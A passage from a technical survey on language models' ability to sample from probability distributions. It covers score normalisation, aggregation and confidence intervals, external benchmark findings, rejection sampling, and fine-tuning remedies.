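The benchmark's target distributions range from coin flips to a log-normal with values in the thousands. Combining a model's scores on these targets into one number requires a common scale and an averaging rule, and both choices affect how models compare.

### Why raw W1 can't be averaged

W1 has the same unit as the sampled numbers, so asking for heights in centimetres instead of metres makes W1 a hundred times larger for the same relative error.

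Two targets in the benchmark show how differences in scale distort an average of raw W1 scores. The middle 90% of the log-normal distribution with μ = 2.5 and σ = 2 spans about 326, compared with 0.43 for the beta distribution with both parameters equal to 7. A model that answered every beta request with 0.5 would have a W1 of 0.10. On the log-normal target, even a perfect sampler has an expected W1 of about 20 with 1,000 draws. Sampling noise on the log-normal target would therefore add almost 200 times as much to the average as complete failure on the beta target.

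Weather forecasters have the same problem. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (Bolin and Wallin, 2019) shows that the continuous ranked probability score, a standard measure for such forecasts, gives more weight to observations with large uncertainty, which can produce unintuitive rankings. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) points out that averaging such a score over several locations implicitly ranks the locations by importance.

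Zhao and colleagues report W1 without normalising it, and their more complex targets also tend to be wider. The distance between the 5% and 95% quantiles averages 1.7 in their simplest tier, 4.2 in the second and roughly 5 in the third, excluding the Cauchy distribution. A model with the same relative error on every target would therefore seem to get worse as the targets became more complex.

### Dividing by the width of the target

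Baldelli and colleagues avoid this by dividing each prompt's W1 by the target's width, the distance between its 5% and 95% quantiles (3.29 for a standard Gaussian). Changing the unit multiplies W1 and the width by the same factor, which cancels. A normalised score of 0.1 means that probability has to move, on average, a tenth of that width to match the target.

Such a score is easier to interpret next to the score of a model with no randomness. If a model always answers *c*, all of its probability has to move from *c* to match the target, so W1 is the target's average distance from *c*. The target's median minimizes this distance, so always answering the median gives the lowest W1 possible without randomness.

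For a uniform distribution on [0, 1], the average distance from the median is 0.25 and the width is 0.9, so the ratio is 0.278. The ratio is √(2/π) / 3.29 = 0.243 for a standard Gaussian and ln 2 / 2.944 = 0.235 for an exponential distribution. The next table applies the same calculation to seven of the 12 held-out families, with the settings in the order listed in the first column.

| Held-out family | Score of the constant answer | Family average |
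|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli, p = 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.100, 0.500, 0.100 | 0.233 |
| Poisson, mean 1, 4, 12 | 0.245, 0.223, 0.250 | 0.239 |
| Maxwell, any scale | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| Chi, 2, 5, 10 degrees of freedom | 0.246, 0.244, 0.243 | 0.244 |
| Weibull, shape 0.5, 1.5, 3 | 0.208, 0.244, 0.245 | 0.233 |
| Truncated Gaussian, three intervals | 0.265, 0.245, 0.264 | 0.258 |
| Zipf, exponent 1, 1.5, 2 | 0.215, 0.172, 0.217 | 0.201 |

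The constant answer generally scores higher on mixtures with several peaks, because their median can lie in a gap where there is little probability. For example, it scores 0.379 on a mixture with equal Gaussian peaks at −4 and 4. Its median score across all 12 families is about 0.25.

A perfect sampler therefore gets a normalised score of about 0.01 on most targets with 1,000 draws, and a model that repeats one well-chosen number gets about 0.25. Three of the untrained models score very close to 0.25 on the held-out families: Gemma-3-27B-it (0.241), Qwen3-14B (0.246) and Gemma-3-12B-it (0.247). The other nine score worse.

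A model can also score near 0.25 without repeating itself. For example, a model that samples a Gaussian with the right standard deviation but a mean 0.8 standard deviations too high scores 0.243. If the mean is right but the standard deviation is wrong, the score is proportional to the error in the standard deviation, so a model with half the correct standard deviation scores 0.121. Qwen3-14B's score of 0.097 after soft-target fine-tuning is equivalent to that of a Gaussian sampler with the right mean and a standard deviation 40% too small.

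### Standard deviation and interquartile range

The standard deviation and the interquartile range (the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles) are two more familiar measures of width. With a good measure, the constant answer should get about the same score on every target, because it fails in the same way each time.

| Target | Divided by standard deviation | Divided by interquartile range | Divided by 5%–95% width |
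|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Standard Gaussian | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Exponential | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Log-normal, σ = 2 | 0.13 | 1.96 | 0.26 |
| Gaussian peaks at −4 and 4 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Cauchy, 1,000 samples | undefined | 2.46 | 0.39 |
| Bernoulli, p = 0.1 | 0.33 | undefined | 0.10 |

The standard deviation doesn't exist for a Cauchy distribution. For the log-normal distribution, rare huge values inflate it so much that a model with no variation gets a misleadingly good score of 0.13. The interquartile range ignores the outer half of the distribution, so long tails count in W1 but not in the width. It is also zero for any coin that lands on one side at least three quarters of the time.

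The 5%–95% width gives the most consistent results, but it can't fix W1 for the Cauchy distribution, where the constant answer's estimated score rises from 0.39 with 1,000 samples to 0.51 with 10,000.

*ChronoCulture* (2026) uses a fourth option for survey questions, dividing W1 by the distance between the lowest and highest answers on the scale. This keeps every score between 0 and 1. The method only works for bounded targets, so it can't be used for a Gaussian, which has no minimum or maximum.

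### Where the width is zero

A coin that gives 1 with probability 0.04 gives 0 in 96% of flips, so its 5% and 95% quantiles are both 0. The gap between them is zero, so dividing an error by that gap is undefined, and a perfect match gives 0/0. The same happens for every coin that gives 1 with probability at most 0.05 or above 0.95, including Arabi and colleagues' coin with probability 0.005. Baldelli and colleagues avoid the problem by using only coins with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

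Just above the limit, the score is finite but penalizes errors only lightly. When the probability of a 1 is 0.06, the width is 1, and a model that never answers 1 scores 0.06, which is better than every fine-tuned model's median on the held-out families.

For integer targets, the width also changes in jumps. A Poisson distribution with mean 4 has a width of 7. Lowering the mean to 3.95 moves the 95% quantile from 8 to 7, which reduces the width to 6, so the same W1 gives a score one-sixth higher.

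One remedy is to divide a model's W1 by the W1 of always answering the median. A model that always answers the median would then score 1 on every target with a finite mean, even a coin with probability 0.04. Researchers usually rescale scores on Atari video games in a similar way, so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1 (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*). For sampling, the two reference points could be a perfect sampler and a constant answer.

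### From 36 prompts to one score

For the held-out families, Baldelli and colleagues average the scores over three prompts in each family, then take the median of the 12 averages. For unseen parameter settings, there is nothing to average within a family, so they take only the median.

Logit KL, which needs no division by the target's width, is averaged at both levels. Every family therefore affects a model's logit KL in proportion to its score, whereas a family whose W1 score is far from the median can get much worse without changing the median W1.

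The order of the steps matters too. Baldelli and colleagues choose the best temperature for each prompt in hindsight and take the median result over prompts. They compare this median with fine-tuned scores that are first averaged within families. One bad prompt raises its family's average but hardly affects a median over 36 prompts, so the comparison probably favours the temperature method somewhat.

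### One reply of order 10³¹

The median limits the influence of valid but absurd replies, such as a value on the order of 10³¹ from the untrained GPT-OSS-20B for a Poisson distribution with mean 1.

The reported normalised W1 for that prompt is 1.4 × 10²⁸. The target's 5% and 95% quantiles are 0 and 3, so multiplying by the distance between them gives a raw W1 of about 4 × 10²⁸. The reply makes up a thousandth of the samples, so its value must have been about 4 × 10³¹. Averaging over the three Poisson prompts gives at least 4.7 × 10²⁷ for the family. An average over the 12 families would still be at least 3.9 × 10²⁶, too large for the model's other results to make a visible difference.

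The median counts the Poisson family's score only as one of the highest, regardless of its size. Up to five of the 12 families can have scores this high without affecting the sixth and seventh scores, which determine the median. Baldelli and colleagues estimate that GPT-OSS-20B's median of 0.635 is about double what it would be without extreme replies.

This protection depends on which families are in the test. According to Baldelli and colleagues' project page, the first version of the benchmark held out only six: Bernoulli, Poisson, Maxwell, truncated Gaussian, chi and Weibull. On those six, the same untrained model has a median of 5,470, so at least three of the scores must be that high or higher. Adding six mostly unaffected families lowered the model's median by a factor of more than 8,000.

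The untrained Llama models produce extreme values in so many families that taking the median does not remove their effect. Llama-3.2-1B-it has a median of 63.5 across the 12 families, so at least six of them score 63.5 or more. For Llama-3.2-3B-it, at least six score 5.2 or more.

Even a very rare fault can cause this. Each family's score depends on up to 3,000 replies. If each reply has a 1 in 3,000 chance of being absurdly large, 63% of families with unbounded targets will contain at least one such reply. For the Poisson target with mean 1, a single reply of 9,000 adds 1 to the family's average. The Llama scores are therefore poor evidence about most of those models' samples, as Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge. They report all the values unmodified, including a median of 1.42 × 10²⁶⁰ for Gemma-3-1B-it with String Seed of Thought.

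### Clipping, trimming and bounded distances

A median can also hide serious failures. Suppose a model scores 0.02 on seven families and 0.6, much worse than a constant answer, on the other five. Its mean is 0.26, but its median is 0.02, close to a perfect sampler's.

Agarwal and colleagues criticise the median because zero scores on nearly half the tasks don't affect it. They recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as more robust than the mean and more informative than the median. In the example, the interquartile mean drops three families at each end and gives 0.21, which does reveal the weakness.

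With 12 families, however, the interquartile mean can handle only three extreme scores, while the median can handle five. It would not make the Llama results easier to read, and it could make GPT-OSS-20B's harder to read. It also hides any weakness confined to a quarter of the families, which might be the heavy-tailed ones.

Clipping sets a ceiling on each prompt's score. With a ceiling of 1, the prompt with the reply of order 10³¹ would score 1 instead of 1.4 × 10²⁸, and an ordinary average would be usable again. But a model that always answered 1,000 would also score 1, even though all of its replies are wrong and only one in a thousand of the first model's are. Agarwal and colleagues propose a similar measure, the optimality gap, which ignores differences beyond a chosen threshold.

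Clipping each reply's contribution is more informative. In the W1 formula, the tester can limit the gap between each sorted sample and its target quantile to one width of the target. The absurd reply then adds only 0.001 to the normalised score, while the model that always answers 1,000 still scores 1. However, a reply of 50 now counts the same as one of 10³¹. The result is also no longer exactly an optimal-transport distance, because pairing values in sorted order doesn't always give the smallest total when the gaps are capped.

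Another bounded distance measures errors on a probability scale instead of in the target's unit. The tester replaces each reply *x* with F(x), the target's CDF at that value, and calculates W1 between the results and a uniform distribution on [0, 1]. The score can't exceed 0.5, and always answering the median gives 0.25 for every continuous target, even a Cauchy one. Integer targets need an extra rule because their CDFs rise in steps. Large errors in the tails almost disappear. For a standard Gaussian, replies of 10 and 10³¹ both become practically 1, although the difference would greatly affect an application that adds up the replies.

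All of these methods lose information, so it makes sense to publish more than one number. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a performance profile, a curve that shows the share of results beyond each possible score. For this benchmark, it could show how many of the 36 prompts score below 0.05, below 0.1 and so on, and one absurd reply could change the curve by at most 1/36 at any point. When Agarwal and colleagues re-examined results on Atari games, the ranking of the algorithms depended on whether they summarized scores by the median or the interquartile mean.

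### What the intervals cover

Baldelli and colleagues use a hierarchical bootstrap to calculate a 95% interval for each score. For the held-out test, they draw 12 families at random with replacement from the original 12, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. For each family drawn, they resample its three prompts in the same way. They then recalculate the model's score, and repeat the procedure 2,000 times. The interval runs from the 2.5% to the 97.5% quantile of the recalculated scores.

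*BountyBench* (2025), a cybersecurity benchmark, similarly resamples software repositories and the tasks within them. It interprets the interval as the range of scores to expect if someone rebuilt the benchmark from the same distribution of repositories and tasks. For the sampling benchmark, the interval shows how much a score depends on which families and prompts the test includes.

Intervals for medians can be very lopsided, as *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) notes for its heavy-tailed scores. The untrained GPT-OSS-20B has a median of 0.635 and an interval from 0.200 to 3,300. If five of 12 families have extreme scores on all their prompts, the original median is still ordinary, but about 38% of the bootstrap draws include those five families six or more times in total, which makes the medians of those draws extreme. A wide interval can therefore be a sign of extreme scores that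 don't affect the original median.

Overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equally good. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) warns against this reading and recommends calculating an interval for the difference between the models' scores. Both models answer the same prompts, so a difficult set of families tends to raise both scores and may leave the difference almost unchanged. Baldelli and colleagues describe soft-target and hard-target fine-tuning as statistically indistinguishable after a similar number of training steps because the soft-target scores lie inside the hard-target intervals, but an interval for the difference would test this better.

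The intervals also leave out variation between training runs. The bootstrap resamples only prompts, but training the same model again with a different random seed would change its weights somewhat, and its score. Agarwal and colleagues resample runs instead. They trained five game-playing algorithms 100 times each and found that medians based on a few runs varied so much that one published ranking was probably reversed.

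Nobody has measured this variation for the sampling benchmark, but some of its training experiments suggest it could matter. Baldelli and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B-it on 32 sampled answers per prompt, divided over one, two or four passes through the data. The scores on six held-out families were 0.122, 0.105 and 0.118. The runs differed in their settings as well as by chance, but their spread of 0.017 is nearly as large as the 0.021 gap between soft-target and hard-target fine-tuning for that model in the main results. Repeating the runs would have taken little compute, since soft-target training took only 2.6 GPU-hours for all 12 models together.

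## What tests from the outside have found

Researchers usually have to test closed models by collecting their outputs. When each number comes from a separate request, the results almost never match the target distribution. Lists written in a single response come closer, but their numbers aren't independent.

### Eleven models on fifteen distributions

Zhao and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions in three tiers of complexity. The simplest tier contains a uniform distribution, a standard Gaussian and a coin with a 0.7 probability of heads. The second has four distributions, including the Poisson, and the third has eight with heavy tails or several parameters. For each distribution, each model wrote 1,000 numbers in one response and also answered 1,000 independent requests for one number, at temperature 1.

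The median model passed one of the 15 tests in batch generation, and the best, GPT-4o, passed six. With independent requests, ten of the 11 models passed none. The W1 averages below leave out the Cauchy target, for which W1 isn't meaningful.

| Model | Batch passes | Independent passes | Mean W1, batch | Mean W1, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Kimi-K2 | 3 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
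| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 2.02 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1 | 0 | 0.62 | 1.10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 0 | 0.77 | 1.65 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

The only independent pass was Llama-4-Scout's, on the coin. Five other models had a W1 of 0.32 on that coin, which suggests that they answered heads every time. (The exact distance would be 0.30, but the reference sample may have contained 68% heads.)

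The failures were large as well as statistically significant. On the uniform distribution from 0 to 1, DeepSeek-V3.2's W1 was 0.009 when it sampled in a batch and 0.15 when it sampled through independent requests. A perfect sampler would score about 0.01, and always answering 0.5 would score 0.25.

Nine of the 11 models had a lower average W1 in batches. If the Cauchy target is included, Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS-120B, like Mistral, do better with independent requests. Cauchy scores cluster around 6 in batches and 3 for independent requests, possibly just because the reference samples differed.

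In the batch results from Zhao and colleagues, models passed 11 of 33 tests in the first and simplest tier, one of 44 in the second and six of 88 in the third. That is a sharp drop after the first tier, not the steady decline with complexity that they conclude. Their table also shows GPT-4o passing on the Cauchy distribution and Llama-4-Scout on the chi-square, although they write that no model passed on either.

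*UnpredictaBench* covers more targets and somewhat newer models. Its 448 problems include named distributions, short random programs, descriptions of random processes and lists to shuffle. Each model answers each problem 100 times, in separate calls. The best model, Nemotron-3 Super 120B, passed 32.6% of the problems. GPT-4o passed 23.9%, GPT-5.4 passed 15.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 4.7%.

These rates are higher than the near-zero ones above mainly because the test is more lenient. It compares only 100 answers with 10,000 reference samples and fails a model only if the p-value is below 0.0001. A model can therefore pass with a gap of up to about 0.22 between the two CDFs, compared with 0.073 in the other study. A sampler whose Gaussian was centred 0.4 standard deviations too high would usually pass.

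Larger and newer models did not generally do better. Qwen3.5-2B passed 17.7% of the problems, while the 397-billion-parameter model in the same series passed 3.4%. GPT-4o beat its successors in both studies. Neither study covers models released in the second half of 2026, so the scores may not apply to them.

### Fixed mismatch and sampling noise

As described earlier, Zhao and colleagues split the expected W1 for independent requests into a fixed mismatch and sampling noise. DeepSeek-V3.2's score of 0.15 on the uniform distribution is nearly all mismatch, because noise alone would produce only about 0.01.

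To study the effect of sample size, Zhao and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 for between 50 and 2,000 values from a Gaussian and from a coin. With independent requests, the Gaussian samples failed the KS test at every size, and W1 rose gradually as the samples grew. They interpret the rise as evidence of a mismatch that larger samples expose.

This interpretation conflicts with a fixed mismatch, because the expected W1 can't increase with sample size when the draws are independent and come from a fixed distribution. Removing each value in turn from a sample of N values gives N smaller samples, and the original sample's distribution is the average of theirs. The W1 of an average of distributions is never greater than the average of their W1s, so the larger sample can't be worse on average. The observed rise must therefore come from chance or from something that changed during the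 experiment, such as the hosted model or the reference sample. The falling p-values are expected even with a fixed mismatch, since larger samples make the same error easier to detect.

### Correction and drift in batches

A model that can see its earlier values can make up for a run of heads with more tails. W1 in batches did improve at first as the requested list grew longer, but it rose steadily beyond 1,000 values. Zhao and colleagues describe this curve with two quantities. *Correction* is the largest improvement on the shortest list's score so far, and *drift* is the rise from the best score so far. If E(N) is the expected W1 for a list of N values, then

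E(N) = E(50) − correction + drift

Suppose W1 is 0.20 for 50 values, falls to 0.08 for 500 and rises to 0.15 for 2,000. At 2,000 values, the correction is the initial fall of 0.12 and the drift is the later rise of 0.07.

The equation holds for any curve, because drift is defined as whatever remains after correction, so it isn't evidence that a model corrected itself. Even a perfect sampler would appear to correct itself, because its expected W1 for a standard Gaussian falls from about 0.18 with 50 values to 0.04 with 1,000. Sampling noise could account for much of the early improvement.

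The later rise is harder to explain as noise. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to small errors that accumulate as the model continues from its own output. However, each list length required a different prompt, and asking for 2,000 numbers may change the model's behaviour from the start. Comparing the first and second halves of the same long list would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Why a balanced list may not be random

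Gu and colleagues used autocorrelation, the correlation between each value in a list and the value a fixed number of places later, to measure how strongly the values depend on each other. For 1,024 independent draws, the autocorrelation should usually lie between −0.06 and 0.06 at every spacing.

They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for uniform random digits in four ways:

| What the model could see | Match to the uniform distribution | Dependence between draws |
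|---|---|---|
| No earlier draws (independent requests) | Poor | Little |
| All earlier draws, one new draw per call | Fairly good | Tended to move away from recent digits |
| Only the last draw | Poor | Alternated between low digits and 7 |
| The list so far, in a single response | Sometimes good | Sometimes repeated every ten digits |

When the model had all its earlier draws in context, autocorrelation was negative at distances from one to about ten, as one would expect from a process that balances its output. For comparison, a generator that shuffles the ten digits afresh for each block of ten would produce every digit equally often, so W1 would be zero. But neighbouring digits would have a correlation of −0.1, and the last digit in each block could be predicted from the first nine.

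The chi-square test could detect such a list if testers also checked for results that match the expected frequencies too closely. For 1,000 independent digits, the statistic averages 9 and falls below 1 in fewer than one in a thousand trials. The block generator always scores 0, which is a perfect pass on the usual test.

Gu and colleagues repeated the batch request many times and found that the first and second values didn't follow the target distribution. The Gaussian lists always started within a narrow range. The first number in a batch has no earlier numbers to compensate for, so a batch can have a good overall distribution while its opening values are as biased as those from independent requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sometimes wrote more than 10,000 values when asked for 1,024.

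This dependence matters more for some uses than others. A teacher who needs 100 answer positions split evenly among four letters might prefer a balanced list, but a student who notices the pattern can predict later answers.

### When the draw is part of a larger task

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether models could follow several distributions while writing image prompts. Each of six models described a person in a coat in 1,000 separate calls. The instructions specified US census proportions for gender and ethnicity, a Gaussian for height, and equal probabilities for seven coat colours.

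Every model missed every target. GPT-4o described men in 75% of its prompts and Llama-4-Scout in 2.8%, against a target of 49.5%. Llama-3.3-70B made 96% of the coats green. Average heights were only two to four centimetres above the target of 169, but the heights varied too little, with standard deviations of 0.9 to 5.6 centimetres instead of 10.

An example in the instructions, which described a Hispanic woman in a blue coat, may have caused some of these errors. Llama-4-Scout may have copied it, since it described women in 97% of its prompts, Hispanic people in 43% (the target was 20%) and blue coats in 19% (the target was 14%). GPT-4o may have avoided the example, since it never described a Hispanic person or a blue coat.

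Requesting one attribute at a time didn't solve the problem. Five models took four such tests each, and the only pass among the 20 was DeepSeek-V3.2 on gender, with 51.9% men. Llama-4-Scout described only women.

In the server-patrol task described earlier, Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro 1,024 times to choose one of four servers with equal probability. It chose C 70% of the time, B 30%, and A and D almost never. Because of this bias, an attacker who targeted D would succeed 99.9% of the time, instead of the 75% expected if the choices were uniform.

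### What models can do with a seed or a random number

Gu and colleagues then separated the source of randomness from the calculation that turns it into a sample. In one experiment, they gave models the code of a simple pseudo-random generator, with a different seed for each call, and asked them to work through the code without running it. The generator multiplies the seed by 1,103,515,245, adds 12,345 and takes the remainder after dividing by 2³¹. For seed 1,000, the remainder is 1,856,145,921, and its last digit, 1, is the sample.

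Gemini 2.5 Pro got the digit right 94% of the time and Qwen3-8B 98%, but the smaller Qwen3-1.7B only 21%. The models also did well on the uniform distribution from 0 to 1. The Gaussian version was much harder, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell below 5%. This version needs two uniform numbers, and the second calculation starts from the large remainder left by the first. The models then had to multiply two numbers of about ten digits each.

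Even the successful uniform samples weren't independent. Gu and colleagues used consecutive seeds, and each new seed increases this generator's output by the same amount, about 0.514, wrapping around at 1. The values are therefore more evenly spread than random draws would be, which explains why several models had a p-value of 1.00. The experiment shows that the models can do the arithmetic, but the goodness-of-fit result is little evidence of randomness.

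In another experiment, the prompt supplied a random number between 0 and 1, and the model only had to convert it into a sample. To choose one of ten digits, it can multiply the number by ten and drop the decimals. For a standard Gaussian, it has to find the corresponding quantile, so 0.0686 becomes about −1.49.

Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test for digits, and those with at least 8 billion also passed for the Gaussian. The four models that passed for digits all had a p-value of 0.23, as one would expect if they had converted the same numbers correctly. Since larger models could produce Gaussian samples when given a suitable random input, the weakness on Gaussians in the generator experiment was mainly a problem with long multiplication.

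When the models had to choose their own seeds, they favoured certain seeds and the bias returned. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning summary described an internal generator that had produced a 3, but the model answered 8.

### Knowing a distribution and drawing from it

The conversion experiment is good evidence that a model can know a distribution without being able to sample from it, because converting 0.0686 to −1.49 requires knowledge of the Gaussian that the prompt doesn't supply. Stating the distribution is weaker evidence. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's average total variation distance was 0.03 when it described five target distributions and 0.52 when it sampled from them. But those prompts specified the probabilities, so the model could give a correct description by repeating them.

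Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, tested a third ability, recognising a distribution from data. They showed Llama-3.1-70B sets of 100 coin flips generated in Python and asked whether each set came from a coin with a stated probability. The model was good at rejecting wrong probabilities. When it judged its own flips, it often didn't recognise the probability it had been asked to sample from, because those flips contained too many ones.

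### Rejection sampling in words

Xiao and colleagues reduced this bias with a method called verbalised rejection sampling. Classical rejection sampling draws candidates from a distribution that is easy to sample from and discards some of them so that the rest follow the target distribution. In the verbalised version, a program flips a fair coin and the model decides whether to accept the result.

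Suppose the target gives 1 a probability of 0.3 and 0 a probability of 0.7. The model should accept every proposed 0 and accept a proposed 1 with probability 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Then 50% of all proposals are accepted 0s and 21% are accepted 1s, so 1s make up 30% of the accepted values. Each sample takes 1.4 proposals on average.

The model still has to decide at random whether to accept each 1, but errors in that decision have less effect on the result. If it accepts ones with probability 0.53 instead of 0.43, their final share is 34.6%, an error of 0.046. In a direct answer, the same error of 0.1 would change the result by the full 0.1. The model only has to accept every 0, which it does reliably.

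One study tested 101 probabilities from 0 to 1, with 100 samples for each, and added up the absolute errors. For Llama-3.1-70B, the total averaged 19.8 with direct sampling and 6.1 with rejection sampling across four wordings of the target. A perfect sampler would score about 3.1 because of sampling noise. Rejection sampling also reduced the total for GPT-4.1-nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-72B, in most cases by more than half.

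A further test separated the effect of the prompt from that of the program's coin. Xiao and colleagues always proposed a 1, so the model's decision was the only source of variation, and adjusted each target so that the correct acceptance probabilities again ran from 0 to 1. The total error was 11.9. The new wording therefore helped somewhat, but it did so because the model often calculated the acceptance probability incorrectly. When the prompt included instructions for calculating it correctly, the error rose to 18.5, almost as high as with direct sampling. With the corrected prompt and the fair coin restored, the error fell to 7.4. So most of the reliable improvement came from the algorithm and the outside coin.

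### Whether models lack an internal sampler

Zhao and colleagues conclude that current language models "lack a functional internal sampler". This is well supported as a description of how the tested models respond to these prompts, but misleading as an explanation, because the decoding software already supplies the randomness. If a model gave A, B, C and D a probability of 0.25 each, its answers would be uniform without any sampler inside the network. Jang and colleagues make the same argument and call the problem a failure of calibration rather than randomness.

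Token probabilities support this explanation. *UnpredictaBench* compared Llama-3.2-1B's token probabilities with its collected answers on two problems and found that they agreed closely, so the bias was present before the software drew any tokens. Gu and colleagues likewise found that OLMo-3-7B-Think gave "3" a probability of 69% when asked for a uniform digit with its reasoning switched off.

The base version of that model, which has had no instruction tuning, gave each digit between 5.7% and 13.6%. Its total variation distance from uniform was 0.11, compared with 0.65 for the tuned version. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and found that the tuned model was less uniform in every pair. Jang and colleagues followed OLMo-2 through its training and found that its average distance from five target distributions grew at each stage after pretraining,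 from 0.24 to 0.44. *UnpredictaBench* reports a slight benefit from instruction tuning in three small models, but its tables show that two of the three did worse afterwards. At least part of the failure therefore seems to come from how developers train models to follow instructions.

Still, these results don't show that base models can sample from any distribution a prompt specifies. One of the five targets gives its options probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. A model that chose uniformly would have a total variation distance of 0.30 from this target, and the three base models that Jang and colleagues tested scored between 0.30 and 0.36. They may do well on uniform targets only because they favour particular options less strongly.

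## Whether training, prompting or temperature improves sampling

Baldelli and colleagues tried three remedies for wrong token probabilities on the same 12 open-weight models: fine-tuning, changing the temperature, and prompting the model to work out a random answer step by step. Fine-tuning brought the samples closer to the target for nearly every model, even on distribution families absent from the training data. Temperature and prompting helped some models, but less, and often led to more invalid replies.

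### Two ways to train on a known distribution

The benchmark has 36 distribution families. Training uses 24 of them, with a grid of parameter values that gives 1,988 prompts, and the other 12 appear only in the test. The test also includes one new parameter setting outside the training range for each training family. For example, the Gaussian training prompts have means from −2 to 2 and standard deviations from 0.5 to 2, while the test uses a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 3.

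Both training methods leave the model's original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional weights, called a LoRA adapter, in the attention layers.

**Soft-target fine-tuning** draws an answer from the target distribution and, at every position in that answer, adjusts the adapter to reduce the KL divergence from the token trie's probabilities to the model's. **Hard-target fine-tuning** also draws an answer but trains the model only to make that answer's tokens more likely, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

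In the earlier example with the values 10, 11, 20 and 21, a single soft-target example trains the model to give "1" and "2" a probability of 1/2 each at the first position. A hard-target example contains only one of the two, so the model needs many examples to learn these probabilities. Hard-target training therefore used 32 sampled answers per prompt and 1,988 weight updates, compared with three answers and 189 updates for soft-target training.

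On average, the two methods still push the model in the same direction. The expected hard-target loss after a prefix *p* is

−Σ q(v | p) ln π(v | p) = D(p) − Σ q(v | p) ln q(v | p)

where D(p) is the soft-target loss. The last term doesn't depend on the model, so both losses are lowest when the model's probabilities equal the target's.

### Results on new distributions

These are the results for five of the models on the 12 held-out families, with 1,000 replies per prompt:

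| Model | Version | Logit KL | Normalised W1 | Valid rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Untrained | 3.272 | 0.246 | 95.5% |
| | Soft-target | 0.314 | 0.097 | 99.8% |
| | Hard-target | 0.314 | 0.116 | 99.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | Untrained | 10.265 | 0.241 | 87.2% |
| | Soft-target | 0.342 | 0.104 | 99.9% |
| | Hard-target | 0.338 | 0.120 | 99.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Untrained | 1.498 | 0.635 | 99.0% |
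| | Soft-target | 0.497 | 0.149 | 99.8% |
| | Hard-target | 0.468 | 0.112 | 99.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | Untrained | 10.115 | 0.370 | 95.0% |
| | Soft-target | 0.477 | 0.244 | 89.1% |
| | Hard-target | 0.421 | 0.183 | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Untrained | 2.688 | 0.313 | 9.5% |
| | Soft-target | 0.675 | 0.237 | 74.9% |
| | Hard-target | 0.653 | 0.209 | 75.7% |

Across the 12 models, each method reduced W1 on the held-out families by a median factor of slightly more than two. On new parameter settings for the training families, hard-target training reduced it by a median factor of four and soft-target training by a factor of two. The one clear failure was Qwen3-0.6B after soft-target training. Its valid rate on the new settings rose from 3% to 96%, but a few extreme numbers raised its W1 from 0.73 to 4.64.

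Even the best held-out score, Qwen3-14B's 0.097, is roughly eight times a perfect sampler's score. The larger models initially scored about the same as always answering the median, and training brought their scores partway from there to those of accurate sampling.

Some held-out families closely resemble the training data. A truncated Gaussian, for example, is a Gaussian cut off at two limits. Others, such as a mixture of four Gaussians, are quite different, since no training family has more than one peak inside its range. After soft-target training, eight of the 12 models have a lower median W1 across all 12 held-out families than across the six simpler ones in the first version of the test, which include no mixtures. This suggests that the models can also handle families unlike the training data, which should otherwise have raised their scores.

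### Whether the gain is real

The logit test favours the five-decimal format. It also uses the same prompt wording as the training, and its score is the loss that soft-target training minimises. A lower logit KL could therefore be partly due to the similarity between the training and the test.

Hard-target training never shows the model the trie's probabilities, but it isn't an independent check, because its loss has the same minimum as the loss for training on those probabilities, and its sampled answers also have five decimals. Its similar scores show that ordinary fine-tuning on random draws is enough to get these results, but they don't rule out an advantage from training on the test's format.

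W1 is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on the format and neither method optimises it. It is clearest for models that hardly ever gave an invalid reply before training, because their scores can't have improved through better compliance and must reflect a change in which numbers they chose. On the six simpler held-out families, the valid rates of the untrained Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B both round to 100.0%. Soft-target training reduced W1 from 0.246 to 0.085 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.326 to 0.230 for Qwen3-4B. Gemma-3-12B-it started with 99.8% valid replies, and its W1 fell from 0.216 to 0.102.

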